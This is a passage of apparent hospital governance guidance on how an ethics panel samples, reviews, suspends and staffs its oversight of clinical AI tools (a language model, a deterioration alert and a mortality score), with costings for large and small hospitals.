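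A panel that read only overridden proposals couldn't estimate the tool's overall error rate. If it reported the 5% error rate for that group as the overall rate, its estimate would be five times too high, and it would miss the six errors that clinicians followed. It also needs a random sample of followed proposals, so that it can weight the error rates by the size of each group (120 overridden and 1,080 followed): (120 × 5% + 1,080 × 0.56%) ÷ 1,200 = 1%. It can't do this with cases that came from complaints, because nobody knows how many similar cases led to no complaint.

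If the panel finds no errors in a year's 120 random records, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. An error-free sample from one quarter is even weaker evidence, so the panel shouldn't lengthen a review interval because of it.

For the deterioration alert, the panel reads 10 random alerts each quarter and the records of 10 patients who collapsed or went to intensive care without an alert. For the mortality score, it reads the records of 10 random flagged patients and 10 whose doctors limited treatment after a high score. If few of these patients have long-term disabilities, the analyst adds some who do.

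### A 60-minute meeting

Two members, at least one of them a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, read each record before the meeting. Both write down their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation.

Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, argue that ethics committees need training and structured templates designed for AI, partly to keep the paperwork manageable. The panel uses a one-page form with five questions:

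- Was the recommendation clinically right, given what was in the record at the time?
- Did it fit what the patient was known to want?
- Did the clinician follow or override it, and why?
- Did the patient know about the AI, and should they have?
- Which other patients could the same problem affect?

A week before the meeting, a coordinator sends members a page of figures for each tool due for review. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends monitoring indicators such as alert volume, override rates and safety events. The analyst breaks these down by patient group. The coordinator also sends a log of changes to the tools, the list of unfinished actions, and up to five cases in which a reader found a problem or the two readers disagreed.

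| Minutes | Item | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Conflicts of interest, current suspensions and overdue actions | Chair |
| 5–15 | Figures for each tool, and changes since the last meeting | Data analyst |
| 15–40 | Up to five cases, five minutes each | The two readers of each case |
| 40–50 | Which patients are at risk, what they should know, and whether care fitted their wishes | Ethicist and patient member |
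| 50–58 | Decisions | Chair |
| 58–60 | Reading back each action, owner and date | Coordinator |

The committee reviews the language model every month. It also reviews the deterioration alert in the first month of each quarter and the mortality score in the second. The third month has time for overdue actions. Each tool's owner answers questions during the first 40 minutes and then leaves so members can speak freely about whether to keep the tool.

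The panel can decide to:

- make no change
- ask for more records
- change a threshold, an instruction or what an output prompts
- restrict the tool to certain wards, patients or uses
- suspend it
- recommend that the governance committee retire it

Every action is assigned to a named person, with a deadline and a way to check the result. For example, the head of pharmacy systems might have until 14 March to block daily methotrexate orders for arthritis, and the analyst would then enter ten test orders to see whether the block works. If the person responsible misses the deadline, the chair tells the chief medical officer. If they miss a second deadline, the panel restricts the tool until the work is done.

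### Urgent suspension between meetings

A dangerous fault can't wait for the next meeting. In Joseph's project on predicting length of stay, named clinical owners could stop the tool if it behaved abnormally or raised safety concerns. In the invented hospital, the tool's clinical owner, the patient safety manager on duty or the panel's chair can each suspend a tool without asking anyone else, if:

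- a recommendation has caused or nearly caused death or serious harm, and the same thing could happen again before the next meeting
- the tool is attaching outputs to the wrong patients or using badly wrong data
- an output has led someone to limit a patient's treatment against the patient's known wishes
- a new version has gone live without passing the hospital's tests

The person who suspends the tool tells the wards within an hour what to use instead, and asks the informatics team to save the logs and record the version. The patient safety manager has staff search for other patients who received the same recommendation and contact anyone in danger that day. Three panel members, including a clinician and the ethicist, meet within two working days to decide whether to restart the tool, restrict it or keep it off. All three must agree to restart it, since the tool's owner may be too eager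 to bring it back.

Suspending a tool also carries risk, and how much depends on the tool. Doctors can manage without the language model by asking a pharmacist. The hospital can turn off the mortality score's prompt with little immediate danger. But if it turns off the deterioration alert, nurses may take longer to notice that a patient is getting worse, so they need to calculate an early-warning score by hand every few hours. On a night when the ward has too few nurses for that, it may be safer to leave a faulty alert on and warn staff about the fault.

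For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't let software switch off the deterioration alert. Joseph's outline includes an automatic return to an earlier version, or to running unseen in the background, when a safety measure fails. Here it would be better for the software to call the patient safety manager, who can find out whether the wards are ready. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends writing a rollback plan in advance. For the language model, the plan should cover what to do if the vendor no longer offers the previous version.

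### Staff hours

The panel reads 240 language-model records a year and 80 for each of the other tools, a total of 400.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 12 one-hour meetings, 7 members | 84 |
| Reading records | 400 records, 2 readers, 10 minutes each | 133 |
| Drawing samples and preparing figures | 6 hours a month | 72 |
| Papers, minutes and following up actions | 5 hours a month | 60 |
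| Triggered reviews | 6 reviews, 10 staff hours each | 60 |
| Testing new versions and the yearly accuracy check | 40 hours in total | 40 |
| Training | 3 hours for each member | 21 |
| **Total** | | **470** |

This is about a quarter of a full-time job, not counting time spent correcting the tools. Little published data is available to check this estimate. If reading a record took 15 minutes, as preparing a case did in Mainz, the total would rise to about 537 hours.

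The typical ethics service can't take on this work without paid time, so the hospital should budget for that time before expanding a tool beyond a pilot. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), which describes a language model that searches patient records at Duke's hospitals, includes training, incident reporting and ongoing monitoring in what to plan for at that stage.

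The hospital could have a second language model screen all 1,200 monthly proposals and flag suspicious ones for the panel. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that scoring criteria written by clinicians cost about 1,000 times as much as criteria generated by a language model, and that the availability of experts was the main limit on how much the researchers could evaluate. The panel should still draw its random sample from all the proposals, including those the second model did not flag, in case both models miss the same errors.

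### A version for a small hospital

A 50-bed hospital with the same tools could manage with a panel of four: a doctor, a pharmacist, a patient member and an ethicist shared with a larger hospital. They would meet for an hour every three months and review 20 records across all the tools, 10 random and 10 targeted. One person would read each record and ask for a second reader only after finding a problem.

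The schedule would take about 65 hours a year: 16 for meetings, about 13 for reading, 20 for preparation and 16 for two triggered reviews. The hospital should keep the full list of triggers and the suspension rule, because they take little time until someone needs them.

The main drawback of this schedule is that it will probably miss rare errors. Forty random records a year have only a 33% chance of including an error that occurs in 1% of recommendations. Small hospitals that use the same version of a tool could pool their findings. If ten hospitals each reviewed 30 random recommendations from that tool, the combined 300 would have a 95% chance of including such an error. Pooling works best for faults in the tool itself, since a fault in how one hospital set it up would appear only in that hospital's 30 records.

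A hospital that can't spare 65 hours a year should use fewer tools. It should give up the language model first, because that model needs the most frequent review and doctors can most easily work without it.
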